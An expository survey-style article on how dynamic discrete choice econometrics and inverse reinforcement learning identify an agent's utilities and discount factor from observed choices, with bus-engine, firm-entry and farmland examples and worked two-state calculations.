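# Exclusion restrictions and varying environments: two ways to identify an agent's utilities from its choices

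## The model that both fields use

Dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics, and inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, both try to infer what someone values from their choices. A standard example is the manager of a bus fleet who decides each month whether to replace an engine or keep it running. The logbooks record the mileage of every bus and the date of every replacement, but not how much the manager dislikes paying for a new engine or how much weight he gives to next year's breakdowns. If he replaces engines late, he may find them very expensive, or he may care little about next year.

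Past frequencies are enough to predict what he will do next month, but predicting what he will do after his circumstances change requires knowing his utilities. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that there is little past data from which to predict the effect of a lower tax. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the same owners would do under other rates. Machine-learning researchers more often want a reward function to train or guide another system. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips.

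### The agent's problem

In each of infinitely many discrete periods, the agent is in one of finitely many states s, takes one of finitely many actions a, and receives a flow utility u(s,a), which machine-learning researchers call the reward. The next state is s' with probability Q_a(s'|s). For each action, these probabilities form a matrix Q_a with one row per current state, and the matrices for all actions make up the transition kernel. The agent multiplies next period's value by a discount factor β, where 0 ≤ β < 1, so an agent with β = 0 considers only its current utility. A transition kernel and a discount factor define an environment, and two environments may share the same utility function.

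Write V(s) for the value of being in state s and choosing well from then on, and v(s,a) for the value of taking action a now and choosing well afterwards. Then

v(s,a) = u(s,a) + β Σ Q_a(s'|s) V(s'),

where the sum runs over next states s'.

In the textbook Markov decision process, V(s) is the largest of the v(s,a), and the agent always takes the best action. This model fits data badly because people in the same observed state make different choices. It is also a poor basis for inference because a constant reward makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Both fields therefore work with an agent whose choices look random, though they explain the randomness differently.

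### The logit rule from unobserved shocks

Economists assume that each period, every action a comes with a shock ε_a that is added to its utility. For example, the mechanic may be on holiday, or a spare engine may be in stock. The agent observes the shocks and takes the action with the largest v(s,a) + ε_a. The analyst does not observe them, so the agent's choice looks to the analyst like a draw from a probability distribution.

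Researchers usually assume that the shocks are independent draws from a type-1 extreme value distribution, also called a Gumbel distribution. With location δ and scale 1, its cumulative distribution function is exp(−exp(−(x − δ))), and its mean is δ plus Euler's constant, about 0.577. Setting δ to about −0.577 makes the mean zero.

The point of this distribution is that it survives taking a maximum. The probability that every total v(s,a) + ε_a lies below x is the product of their individual distribution functions. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is again a Gumbel distribution function, with its location raised by ln Σ exp v(s,a). The mean of the best total is therefore

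V(s) = ln Σ exp v(s,a),

summing over actions. A standard integral gives the probability that action a comes out on top:

p(a|s) = exp v(s,a) / Σ exp v(s,b) = exp(v(s,a) − V(s)).

This is the multinomial logit rule, which machine-learning researchers call softmax. When β = 0, it reduces to the static logit model that economists already used for one-off choices, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes. For any β below 1, the equations for v and V have exactly one solution, because applying them to a guess for V multiplies its distance from the solution by at most β. Utilities and an environment therefore imply one set of choice probabilities. The inverse problem is to recover the utilities from those probabilities.

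Centring the shocks at zero is a convenience. Kang (2026) shows in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that a different mean shifts all the values by the same constant without changing the choice probabilities.

### The same rule from a preference for entropy

Models in inverse reinforcement learning usually have no hidden shocks. The agent chooses the probabilities p(·|s) directly and receives, on top of u, a bonus equal to their entropy, −Σ p(a|s) ln p(a|s). Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when it takes every action equally often. The bonus keeps a learning system exploring and makes behaviour vary smoothly with the reward.

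In a given state this agent maximises Σ p(a|s) v(s,a) plus the entropy, subject to the probabilities summing to one. The first-order condition is v(s,a) − ln p(a|s) − 1 − η = 0, where η is the multiplier on the constraint. This makes p(a|s) proportional to exp v(s,a), which is the logit rule. Substituting the rule back into the objective gives a maximum of ln Σ exp v(s,a), which is the economists' V(s), so the two agents solve the same equations. Kang states as a theorem that, with unit-scale, mean-zero shocks for one agent and an entropy weight of 1 for the other, the same utilities and discount factor produce the same values, choice probabilities and distribution of observed histories, so no one could distinguish the two agents from a record of states and actions.

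The entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, can replace hidden shocks because it equals the expected benefit of being able to respond to them. An agent takes a rarely chosen action only when the shock to that action is unusually large. For extreme-value shocks, the average shock on a chosen action is exactly −ln p(a|s), and averaging this over actions gives the entropy.

Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' reading because they find it unclear why a person should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They mention one defence, that entropy measures the effort of learning about the options, but this applies to a single choice and does not extend easily to sequences. The match also extends beyond this distribution. *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks* (Mai and Jaillet, 2020) shows that more general penalties and bonuses on the choice probabilities correspond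 to models in which the distribution of the random rewards is itself uncertain.

The equivalence holds for *maximum causal entropy* methods, which date from 2010, but not for all inverse reinforcement learning. Earlier maximum-entropy methods weight a whole history by the exponential of its total reward, and Cao and colleagues observe that this implicitly treats the agent as myopic. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, from 2007, applies the logit formula to values computed as though there were no shocks, so its agent makes random mistakes that it doesn't anticipate.

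Both models have a scale parameter, which is the spread of the shocks in one and the weight on entropy in the other. As it goes to zero, the agent always takes the best action, and as it grows, the agent's choices approach equal frequencies. Setting it to 1 fixes the unit of utility.

Because the two fields derived these equations separately, most of the objects have two names. The letter Q can confuse readers who move between the fields, because machine-learning papers use it for the action value v.

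| Symbol | Econometrics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| u | flow utility, per-period payoff | reward |
| p | conditional choice probability | policy |
| v | choice-specific value | soft Q-function |
| V | McFadden surplus, expected value before the shocks | soft value function |
| v − V | log choice probability | advantage |
| Q_a | transition probabilities, the agent's beliefs | transition kernel, dynamics |
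| scale of 1 | standard deviation of shocks, up to a fixed factor | entropy weight, temperature |
| none | agent, decision maker | expert, demonstrator |
| none | reference action | anchor action |

An economist who says "policy" usually means a tax or a regulation.

### From choice probabilities back to utilities

Take logarithms of the logit rule and replace v(s,a) by its definition. Rearranging gives

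u(s,a) = ln p(a|s) + V(s) − β Σ Q_a(s'|s) V(s').

Identification arguments in both fields start from this identity or a close variant. Anyone who knew the choice probabilities, the environment and V could compute every utility. But nobody observes V, and choices in a single environment do not reveal it.

What choices do reveal is differences in value between actions. Divide the logit rule for action a by the rule for some reference action K, and V(s) cancels:

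ln p(a|s) − ln p(K|s) = v(s,a) − v(s,K).

Economists call this the Hotz–Miller inversion, after Hotz and Miller (1993). If, at some mileage, the fleet manager keeps the old engine three times as often as he replaces it, then keeping it at that mileage is worth ln 3, or about 1.1 units, more to him than replacing it. The inversion is a log ratio here because of the logit form. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) uses a general version that works for any known continuous shock distribution, with a different function from choice probabilities to value differences for each.

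The logit rule for K also gives V(s) − v(s,K) = −ln p(K|s). Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, call this quantity the excess surplus. It is what the agent gains from having actions other than K available, and the analyst can compute it directly from the data.

A difference in value is not yet a difference in utility, however. Writing out both values gives

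v(s,a) − v(s,K) = u(s,a) − u(s,K) + β Σ [Q_a(s'|s) − Q_K(s'|s)] V(s').

The left side is known. The right side is the sum of the agent's current utility and the utility it expects later, and the inversion gives only that sum. Exclusion restrictions and varied environments are two ways to separate its parts.

### What the analyst sees and what the analyst assumes

The data are states and actions. Cao and colleagues estimate p(a|s) as the fraction of visits to state s in which the agent takes action a, and Q_a(s'|s) as the fraction of those times that s' comes next. As the history grows, these fractions converge to the true probabilities, provided some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The logit agent takes every action with positive probability, so every action is eventually sampled. Economists more often pool data from many people over a few periods, assuming that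 they share the same utilities.

The analyst assumes everything else in the model. The shocks enter utility additively, and the analyst must choose their distribution because, as Magnac and Thesmar show, choice data cannot determine it. The shocks are also independent over time, given the observed state and action, and do not affect which state comes next. This amounts to assuming that the analyst observes every lasting influence on the agent's utility. A manager's lasting private dislike of one make of engine would violate this assumption.

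The agent must also hold correct beliefs. An analyst who estimates Q_a from the data and treats it as the agent's beliefs is assuming that the agent expects what actually tends to happen. Magnac and Thesmar call this quite a strong assumption, because in their setting it means that agents know economy-wide shocks in advance. Machine-learning papers similarly assume, with less discussion, that the expert is optimal for the entropy-regularised problem and that the analyst knows the kernel and the entropy weight. Much of what follows in both literatures depends on these assumptions.

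The discount factor doesn't fit neatly into either list. Cao and colleagues take it as known. Abbring and Daljord say that empirical economists usually do the same, fixing it at a plausible value such as 0.95, and their own paper tries to improve on this practice.

### What it means to identify something

Magnac and Thesmar call two sets of utilities and discount factors *observationally equivalent* if they imply the same choice probabilities in every state. A model is identified if no two distinct sets are equivalent. Identification does not depend on sample size. Even an analyst with unlimited data, who knew p and Q_a exactly, could not tell equivalent sets apart, so a better estimator cannot fix a failure of identification.

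The definition can be applied to one quantity at a time. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call a function of the parameters identifiable if all observationally equivalent structures give it the same value. The discount factor could then be identified when the utilities are not, or vice versa. Economists call a quantity point identified if only one value fits, and set identified if several values fit but the assumptions rule out others.

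Choices can never identify a constant c added to u in every state and for every action. Adding it raises V by c/(1 − β) everywhere, and the identity above still holds with the same choice probabilities. The same is true in every other environment, whatever its kernel or discount factor, so observing the agent in more environments doesn't help. The constant doesn't affect predictions either, because it changes no choice in any environment. Machine-learning theorems therefore identify the reward only "up to a constant". Economists usually remove the constant by convention, setting the utility of the reference action to zero, but this is a much stronger restriction because it fixes a separate number in every state.

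Proofs of identification tend to end in linear equations, with coefficients computed from the transitions and sometimes from the choice probabilities. A *rank condition* requires those equations to contain enough independent information to determine the unknowns. With one equation in one unknown, such as 3β = 2.7, the coefficient only has to be nonzero. With more unknowns, the condition is on the rank of the coefficient matrix, which is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) compares two environments, each with an unknown value function, so there are twice as many unknowns as states. It requires a rank one less than the number of unknowns, because the additive constant can never be determined.

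### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and move. Staying always keeps the agent in its current state, and moving always takes it to the other one. Utility is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, whatever the action, and β = 0.5.

The agent can reach the same two states next period from either state, so the states differ only in that state 2 gives one more unit of utility now, and V(2) = V(1) + 1. Putting this into the log-sum formula for state 1 gives V(1) = 0.5 V(1) + ln(1 + e^0.5), so V(1) is about 1.948 and V(2) about 2.948.

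| State | Action | Utility u | Value v | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 0 | 0.974 | 0.378 |
| 1 | move | 0 | 1.474 | 0.622 |
| 2 | stay | 1 | 2.474 | 0.622 |
| 2 | move | 1 | 1.974 | 0.378 |

The identity recovers the utilities. For moving in state 1, it gives ln 0.622 + 1.948 − 0.5 × 2.948 = −0.474 + 1.948 − 1.474 = 0.

In each state, the log odds of choosing the better action are 0.5, which equals β(V(2) − V(1)). This preference comes entirely from concern for the next period. If β were 0, an agent with the same utilities would stay and move equally often, because its action doesn't affect what it gets now. But an observer who had only the last column could just as well suppose that the agent cares nothing for the future and likes moving in state 1 and staying in state 2.

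## What choices in a single environment leave undetermined

The ambiguity in the two-state example arises in every model of this kind. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with proving in 1993 that any dynamic model has a static counterpart, with β = 0, that implies the same choices. In the example, the static counterpart assigns a utility of 0 to staying, 0.5 to moving from state 1 and −0.5 to moving from state 2. John Rust stated in 1994 that choices generally do not identify these models, and Magnac and Thesmar then worked out exactly how much the choices leave undetermined.

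### Fixing the utility of one action

Suppose the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the utility of the reference action K in every state. Magnac and Thesmar show in Proposition 2 that exactly one set of utilities for the other actions then fits the choice probabilities. If the analyst changes any of the three assumptions, some set of utilities will again fit perfectly, so the analyst cannot tell from the data which assumptions were right.

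They prove this for an agent with two periods, so they also have to fix the value of K in the second period. In the infinite-horizon model used here, K has the same utility in every period, and that utility determines its value in the next period.

The proof is a recipe for computing the utilities. Write u_a, ln p_a and V as columns with one entry per state, and let I be the identity matrix. The identity that links utilities to choice probabilities becomes

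u_a = ln p_a + (I − βQ_a)V.

For the reference action, u_K = ln p_K + (I − βQ_K)V. An analyst who has fixed u_K can solve this for V:

V = (I − βQ_K)⁻¹(u_K − ln p_K).

Putting this V back into the identity gives the utility of every other action.

The inverse of I − βQ_K always exists. Each row of Q_K is a set of probabilities, so Q_K x only averages the entries of x, and the largest entry of βQ_K x in absolute value is smaller than that of x unless x is zero. So no nonzero x satisfies (I − βQ_K)x = 0. The inverse equals I + βQ_K + β²Q_K² + …, so V is the discounted sum of what the agent would get each period by taking K forever and the excess surplus −ln p_K that it gains each period from being free to do something else.

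Two common assumptions about how the problem ends do not determine the utilities. Economists often assume that one action ends it, as when a worker retires for good, or that it stops at a known date. Magnac and Thesmar show that making K such a final action adds no information about the utilities. Knowing K's value at a final date is also far from enough, because the analyst still needs K's utility in every earlier period.

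### Choosing the value function instead

Cao and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that for any choice probabilities that are all positive, any β below 1, and any function V of the state, exactly one reward produces those probabilities and has V as its value function. That reward is u_a = ln p_a + (I − βQ_a)V.

This reward produces the choice probabilities p. Adding βQ_a V to it gives the value of each action, v(s,a) = ln p(a|s) + V(s). Because the probabilities sum to 1, the sum of exp v(s,a) over actions is exp V(s), so the log-sum formula returns V(s). That formula has only one solution, so V is the agent's value function, and the logit rule gives back p. Cao and colleagues prove the uniqueness with Jensen's inequality.

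By the theorem, choices in one environment carry no information about which states the agent prefers. An analyst could assume that the fleet manager is happiest when the engines are worn out, and then construct running and replacement costs under which the manager would make exactly the choices recorded in the logbooks.

Without further restrictions, the model cannot be tested with choices from a single environment, because any behaviour that gives every action a positive probability in every state is optimal for some reward, whatever the discount factor. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the estimated utilities are correct.

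### One free number per state

Because I − βQ_K is invertible, the reference utility u_K and the value function V correspond one-to-one. Econometricians' freedom to choose u_K is therefore equivalent to machine-learning researchers' freedom to choose V.

With n states and k actions, there are nk utilities. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so the data supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n utilities free. For example, if the fleet's buses are grouped into 90 mileage bands, there are 180 utilities for keeping and replacing but only 90 replacement probabilities. One of the 90 free numbers is the additive constant that never affects a choice, but the other 89 can affect predictions.

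Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, eliminate V and write the relationship directly between utilities:

u_a = A_a u_K + ln p_a − A_a ln p_K, where A_a = (I − βQ_a)(I − βQ_K)⁻¹.

Everything here except u_K comes from the data and the assumed β. They point out that any restrictions strong enough to determine the utilities are equivalent to stipulating a particular u_K. A researcher who instead assumes, for example, that the replacement cost is the same at every mileage still chooses u_K indirectly.

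Machine-learning researchers knew a version of this freedom as *potential shaping*. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that, for any function φ of the state, a designer can add βφ(s') − φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s' without changing the optimal policy, whatever the transition kernel. Along any path, the bonuses cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state. Two rewards that fit the same choices, with value functions V and V + h, differ by h(s) − β Σ Q_a(s'|s)h(s'), which is the average shaping bonus when φ = −h. Cao and colleagues note that, for the entropy-regularised agent in a fixed environment, only rewards that differ in this way fit the same choices. A shaping bonus depends on the state the agent actually reaches, but u(s,a) contains only the bonus's average under the kernel where the analyst observed the agent. If the kernel changes and u(s,a) stays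 the same, the bonuses no longer cancel.

### When setting a utility to zero matters

Economists often call setting u_K = 0 in every state a normalisation, as though it were like choosing where to put zero on a thermometer. In a static model it is. If β = 0, or if actions do not affect the next state, A_a is the identity matrix and

u_a − u_K = ln p_a − ln p_K.

The data then give the difference in utility between any two actions, and static choices depend only on these differences. Setting u_K to zero only expresses the other utilities relative to that of K. Even so, Kalouptsidi and colleagues note that it can mislead a researcher who wants to raise one utility by 10 per cent, because the size of that increase depends on where zero is.

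In a dynamic model, an analyst who wrongly sets u_K to zero will estimate the utility of action a as u_a − A_a u_K. The wrong utilities fit choices in the original environment because the error, A_a u_K, depends on that environment's transition kernel and discount factor. In a new environment with a different matrix, Ã_a, the error would have to be Ã_a u_K to have no effect on choices, but the analyst has fixed it at A_a u_K.

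Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, show that with two actions the prediction will be wrong unless these two quantities are equal. They are equal if K has the same utility in every state, because A_a and Ã_a both leave a constant column unchanged. If the two kernels differ enough, the quantities are equal only in that case. Setting u_K to zero therefore assumes that the payoff from K does not vary with the state. If K is replacing the engine, the assumption is that a replacement costs the same whatever the old engine's mileage, which might be roughly true. If K is keeping the engine, the assumption is that a worn engine costs no more to run than a new one, but people replace engines because worn ones cost more to run.

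Some predictions are unaffected by a wrong u_K. Norets and Tang show that this is true when the kernel stays the same and the utilities change by known amounts, or when all utilities are multiplied by the same number. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that these are essentially the only changes linear in the utilities for which it is true under every possible kernel. Predictions are also unaffected when an action is removed, provided that the states and the remaining transitions stay the same.

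These predictions are safe because, for each starting state, the choices identify the difference between the discounted utility of taking action a forever and that of taking K forever. A grant of known size changes this difference by a known amount, so the analyst can work out the new choices without knowing the utilities. A new kernel, however, changes the difference by an amount that depends on the utilities.

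The amount must be known in advance. In his 1987 study of bus engines, Rust varied the replacement cost to trace the demand for new engines. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that choices alone do not determine how demand responds to a percentage increase in that cost. The response also depends on Rust's assumptions that the replacement cost is the same at every mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to run.

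### The two-state example in a new environment

In the environment of the earlier example, call it A, the agent moves with probability 0.622 from state 1 and 0.378 from state 2. An analyst who knows that β = 0.5 sets the utility of staying to zero. Staying never changes the state, so Q_K = I and V = −2 ln p_K, which gives V(1) = 1.948 and V(2) = 0.948. The utility of moving from state 1 is then

ln 0.622 + 1.948 − 0.5 × 0.948 = 1,

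and the same calculation for state 2 gives −1.

These utilities fit the choices perfectly, but they reverse the agent's ranking of states 1 and 2. Being in state 2 is actually worth one unit more to the agent than being in state 1, but the normalised utilities make it worth one unit less and explain the agent's move out of state 1 by a reward for moving.

Both sets of utilities still give correct predictions about the effect of a known bonus. Under either set, adding 0.5 to the utility of moving from state 1 raises the probability of that move from 0.622 to 0.698.

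The agent now faces environment B, where moving is unreliable and lands it in each state with probability one half. With the true utilities, the log odds of moving from state 1 are 0.25d, where d = V(2) − V(1). Subtracting the log-sum formula for state 1 from the one for state 2 gives 0.5d = 1 − 0.25d, so d = 4/3 and the probability of moving is 0.583. With the normalised utilities, the log odds are 1 + 0.25d, the same subtraction gives d = −4/3, and the probability is 0.661.

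| Utilities | β | Stay (state 1, state 2) | Move (state 1, state 2) | Chance of moving from state 1 in A | In B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.622 | 0.583 |
| Normalised | 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0.622 | 0.661 |
| Static counterpart | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.622 | 0.622 |

The normalised prediction gets even the direction of the change wrong. The true agent moves to get to state 2, so it has less reason to move when half its attempts fail. The normalised agent collects a unit each time it tries to move from state 1, so it has more reason to move when a failure can leave it there to collect another. The static agent doesn't care where it lands, so it behaves as before. No amount of data from environment A could show which of the three predictions is right.

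### Entry costs, scrap values and farmland

Applied economists run into the same problem when they study why firms enter and leave markets. A firm pays an entry cost when it starts and a fixed cost in each later period that it operates, and it receives a scrap value when it closes. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, show that the three amounts cannot be separated using the usual data on entry and exit. Most of the applications they review set the scrap value to zero, and several others set the fixed cost to zero. They find that these assumptions can produce large errors and reverse the sign of a predicted effect.

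Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a numerical example with a discount factor of 0.95. They compute a firm's choices from known costs, recover the costs under each of the two restrictions, and then predict how often the firm will enter if entry becomes cheaper. The last two columns of the table below give the probability that it enters when demand is low, which is 73.0 per cent before any subsidy.

| Costs used | Scrap value | Entry cost | Fixed cost | Entry after a subsidy of 0.9 | Entry after a 10 per cent cut in entry cost |
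|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 9 | 5.5 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Scrap value set to 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 6 | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost set to 0 | 120 | 113.5 | 0 | 80.3% | 99.8% |

The strange estimates follow from the freedom to choose V. Setting the scrap value to zero lowers the value of already being in the market by 10. A firm that enters now is in the market next period, so entering is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 less, and the estimated entry cost must fall from 9 to −0.5 to explain why firms still enter. Setting the fixed cost to zero instead raises the value of being in the market by 110, so the estimated entry cost must rise to offset this.

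The predicted effect of a subsidy of 0.9 is the same under all three sets of costs, because the subsidy is a known amount. A 10 per cent cut in the entry cost is also worth 0.9 to a firm with the true costs, but it is worth 11.35 to a firm whose entry cost is 113.5, and it acts as a small tax on a firm whose entry cost is negative.

Some changes in the transition kernel do not make the predictions differ. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues change how demand evolves in this example, all three sets of costs again give identical predictions. Demand affects only the firm's variable profit, which they assume the researcher has already measured from prices and quantities. A change in the price of land could make the predictions differ because, as Aguirregabiria and Suzuki point out, that price can enter the entry cost, the fixed cost and the scrap value, which cannot be separated using the data. In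 *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues accept that choices determine only a limited set of predictions exactly, and study how far the data can narrow the range of the others.

Another solution is to find data on V itself. Kalouptsidi and colleagues do this for American farmland, where each year an owner decides whether to plant crops. Scott's earlier study of the same decision set the utility of not planting to zero, apart from measured returns. Kalouptsidi and colleagues instead use a field's resale price to measure its value to the owner, which supplies the missing number for each state. This approach requires its own assumptions about the land market, chiefly that a field sells for what it is worth to its owner.

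Using the resale prices, they reject Scott's restriction. They estimate the utility of not planting a field that grew crops the year before at about −$2,380 an acre (95 per cent confidence interval −$4,050 to −$1,900). The two sets of estimates still give the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, which is one of the predictions that choices identify. But they give different responses to a tax on fertiliser, which raises the cost of replanting, and some of those responses are in opposite directions.

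## Exclusion restrictions that identify the discount factor

If the analyst sets the utility of the reference action to zero, each value of β gives exactly one set of utilities that fits the choices. The analyst then only needs to find β, and one more equation might be enough. Researchers usually assume a value for β, but *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) reports that several recent studies estimated values below 0.9, the bottom of the range usually assumed.

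Economists who want to estimate the discount factor β usually look for something that changes what the agent can expect later without changing what it gets now. If the agent's choices respond, it must care about the future, and the size of the response should show how much. For example, Chevalier and Goolsbee's 2009 study of textbook demand assumed that a book's expected resale price doesn't affect what a student gets from it today. Studies of green technology have used regulations that changed the future expenses of households and firms but not their current ones.

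There are two ways to turn this idea into an assumption, and applied researchers often confuse them. Magnac and Thesmar assume that an action has the same current value in two states, where current value includes part of the agent's future utility. Abbring and Daljord assume that the action has the same flow utility in both states.

### Equal current values

Let m be the column of excess surpluses, m(s) = −ln p(K|s), and let Q_a(s) be the row of Q_a for state s. Then Q_a(s)m is the excess surplus the agent can expect next period if it takes action a in state s now. The value of a state is the value of taking K there plus the excess surplus, so V = v_K + m. Putting this into the equation for differences in value gives

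ln p(a|s) − ln p(K|s) = β[Q_a(s) − Q_K(s)]m + U_a(s),

where U_a(s) = u(s,a) − u(s,K) + β[Q_a(s) − Q_K(s)]v_K.

The current value U_a(s) is what the agent gains by taking a now and K next period, rather than K in both periods, if it chooses optimally after that.

Now suppose that U_a is the same in two states, s₁ and s₂. Write L for the difference in log odds between them, which the analyst can compute from the choice probabilities, and let

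D = Q_a(s₁) − Q_K(s₁) − Q_a(s₂) + Q_K(s₂).

Subtracting the equation for s₂ from the one for s₁ removes the current values and leaves

L = βDm.

This is the equation behind Magnac and Thesmar's Proposition 4. L and Dm are known numbers, so β = L/(Dm) as long as Dm is not zero, which is all the rank condition requires. In Abbring and Daljord's numerical example with three states and two actions, L = 0.04 and Dm = 0.1291, so β = 0.31.

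The rank condition requires the transitions to differ and the excess surplus to vary across states. If the excess surplus is the same in every state, Dm is zero however much the transitions differ, because the agent has no reason to care which state it reaches. An analyst can check the rank condition in the data before estimating anything.

An advantage of the proposition is that it does not require u_K to be zero. It identifies β and the current values, but the utilities still depend on what the analyst assumes about K. If the current value is the same at several pairs of states, each pair gives an equation for β, and the analyst can check whether the equations agree.

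It is hard to know when two current values are equal. U_a(s) contains v_K, which depends on β and on everything the agent expects to happen after next period. U_a(s) also compares two odd plans, because few people think about doing something now and then switching to the reference action for exactly one period. Outside special cases, Abbring and Daljord find it hard to think of natural experiments that change the expected excess surplus but not the current value.

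Their example of the confusion is a 2016 study of housing choice by Bayer and colleagues, which cited Magnac and Thesmar as showing that a model is identified by "a variable that shifts expectations but not current utility". In the study, this variable was a neighbourhood's past amenities. Residents enjoy only today's amenities, but past ones help to predict how the neighbourhood will change. This is a restriction on utility. Past amenities can still change v_K, because they affect how good the neighbourhood will be when the household makes its next choice, and so they can change the current value too. The mistake is easy to make because "current value" sounds like current utility.

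### Equal utilities

Abbring and Daljord therefore work out what follows from the assumption that applied researchers actually defend. They set u_K = 0 in every state, which gives V = (I − βQ_K)⁻¹m, and the log odds become

ln p(a|s) − ln p(K|s) = u(s,a) + β[Q_a(s) − Q_K(s)](I − βQ_K)⁻¹m.

Suppose that taking action a in state s₁ gives the same utility as taking action b in state s₂. The two actions may be the same, or the two states may be the same, but not both. With b in place of a wherever L and D refer to s₂, subtracting one equation from the other gives

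L = βD(I − βQ_K)⁻¹m.

The discount factor β is again the only unknown in the equation. For any β that solves it, there are utilities that fit all the choices and satisfy the restriction, so the choices and this restriction cannot narrow β down any further.

It is no longer linear, however. Expanding the inverse gives

L = βDm + β²DQ_K m + β³DQ_K² m + …

The first term is Magnac and Thesmar's. The others appear because β is the weight the agent puts on next period's value and also helps determine that value, which depends on later periods. A small response could come from an impatient agent who stands to gain a lot or from a patient agent who stands to gain little.

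In the three-state example, if the restriction is on utility instead of current value, the same data fit both β = 0.34 and β = 0.95. The relevant difference in future value is about 0.12 at β = 0.34. At β = 0.95 it is about 0.04, because effects in later periods offset most of the effect in the next period. Multiplying by β gives a response of about 0.04 in both cases. As β increases, the right-hand side of the equation rises to about 0.07 near β = 0.75 and then falls towards zero, so it passes through 0.04 twice.

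Under one of the two answers, the agent gives a payoff five periods away less than half a per cent of the weight it gives a payoff today, and under the other it gives it 77 per cent. Bayer and colleagues' restriction could leave the same kind of ambiguity.

### How many discount factors can fit

Abbring and Daljord's Theorem 1 limits the ambiguity when at least one of L and Dm is not zero. The solutions between 0 and 1 are then isolated points, and only finitely many lie below any cut-off less than 1. There can still be an infinite sequence of solutions that approaches 1, but a researcher who is willing to rule out, say, values above 0.999 has only finitely many to find.

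By the expansion above, the difference between the two sides of the equation is a power series in β that converges for −1 < β < 1. If the zeros of such a function accumulate at a point inside this interval, the function is zero throughout it. The theorem's condition ensures that the difference is not zero throughout the interval. The right-hand side is zero at β = 0, so if L is not zero, the two sides differ there. If L is zero, the condition implies that Dm, the slope of the right-hand side at β = 0, is not zero, so the two sides differ at nonzero β close to 0.

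Hao and colleagues report that *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) replaced this with an explicit bound. The inverse of I − βQ_K is a matrix of polynomials in β divided by the determinant of I − βQ_K. Multiplying the equation by that determinant gives a polynomial equation in β of degree at most n, the number of states, so it has at most n solutions. Hao and colleagues also show that β = 1 is always a solution. Since the model excludes β = 1, at most n − 1 solutions remain. The three-state example has two solutions, so it reaches this bound.

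In a model with 90 mileage bands, a limit of 89 is not very useful, but the actual number of solutions may be far smaller. The rank condition does not determine this number. Dm is not zero in the example with two solutions, but it is zero in another three-state example from Abbring and Daljord, where only β = 0.90 fits. In this example, D compares ending up in state 3 with ending up in state 1, and the excess surplus is 0.69 in both. An agent that starts in state 3 and keeps taking the reference action stays there and gets 0.69 every period. If it starts in state 1, it moves to state 2 and gets 0.65 from then on. The states therefore differ only from the second period onwards, and the right-hand side is about 0.0098β²/(1 − β). This increases with β, so it equals the observed response of 0.08 at only one value of β.

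If the right-hand side always rises or always falls as β increases, at most one value of β can fit, and economic reasoning can sometimes show that this condition holds. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, women decide each period whether to work. Working tends to raise their experience from novice to learner to seasoned, and not working tends to lower it. Novices and learners get the same utility from work, but learners work 56 per cent of the time and novices 44 per cent, because learners are closer to a seasoned worker's pay and have experience to lose. Every term in the expansion has the same sign, so only the true value, 0.80, fits. The current-value restriction would require β to be about 2.

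### Stopping, renewal and final periods

The later terms in the expansion also disappear if the agent's present choice stops affecting its state after a finite number of periods, which economists call *finite dependence*. In Abbring and Daljord's version, ρ-period dependence means that if the agent takes K in each of the next ρ periods, it is then as likely to be in any given state whether it took a or K at the start. In symbols, Q_a(s₁)Q_K^ρ = Q_K(s₁)Q_K^ρ, and the same must hold for action b in state s₂.

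Every term in β to the power ρ + 1 or higher is then zero. This leaves a polynomial of degree at most ρ, so at most ρ discount factors can fit (Theorem 2). If ρ is 1, the equation is linear and β has a single solution.

In the standard case, K is replacing an engine. Replacement resets the mileage to zero, so if the manager replaces the engine next month, it makes no difference whether he also replaced it this month. The value of replacing is then the same at every mileage, so the terms in v_K cancel and the current value equals the utility. Magnac and Thesmar's restriction is then the same as Abbring and Daljord's.

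The theorem still requires two mileages at which running a bus costs the same. Abbring and Daljord doubt that this is plausible for Rust's buses, where mileage is the only state variable. The manager's cost curve would have to be flat over some range of mileages, and the analyst would have to know which range.

A model of firm entry and exit also has one-period dependence if market conditions evolve independently of what the firm does and leaving the market is free. Here K is the choice to stay out. After a year out of the market, the firm is an outsider whether or not it operated the year before that. If two market conditions give the same profits but have different prospects, the equation for β is linear.

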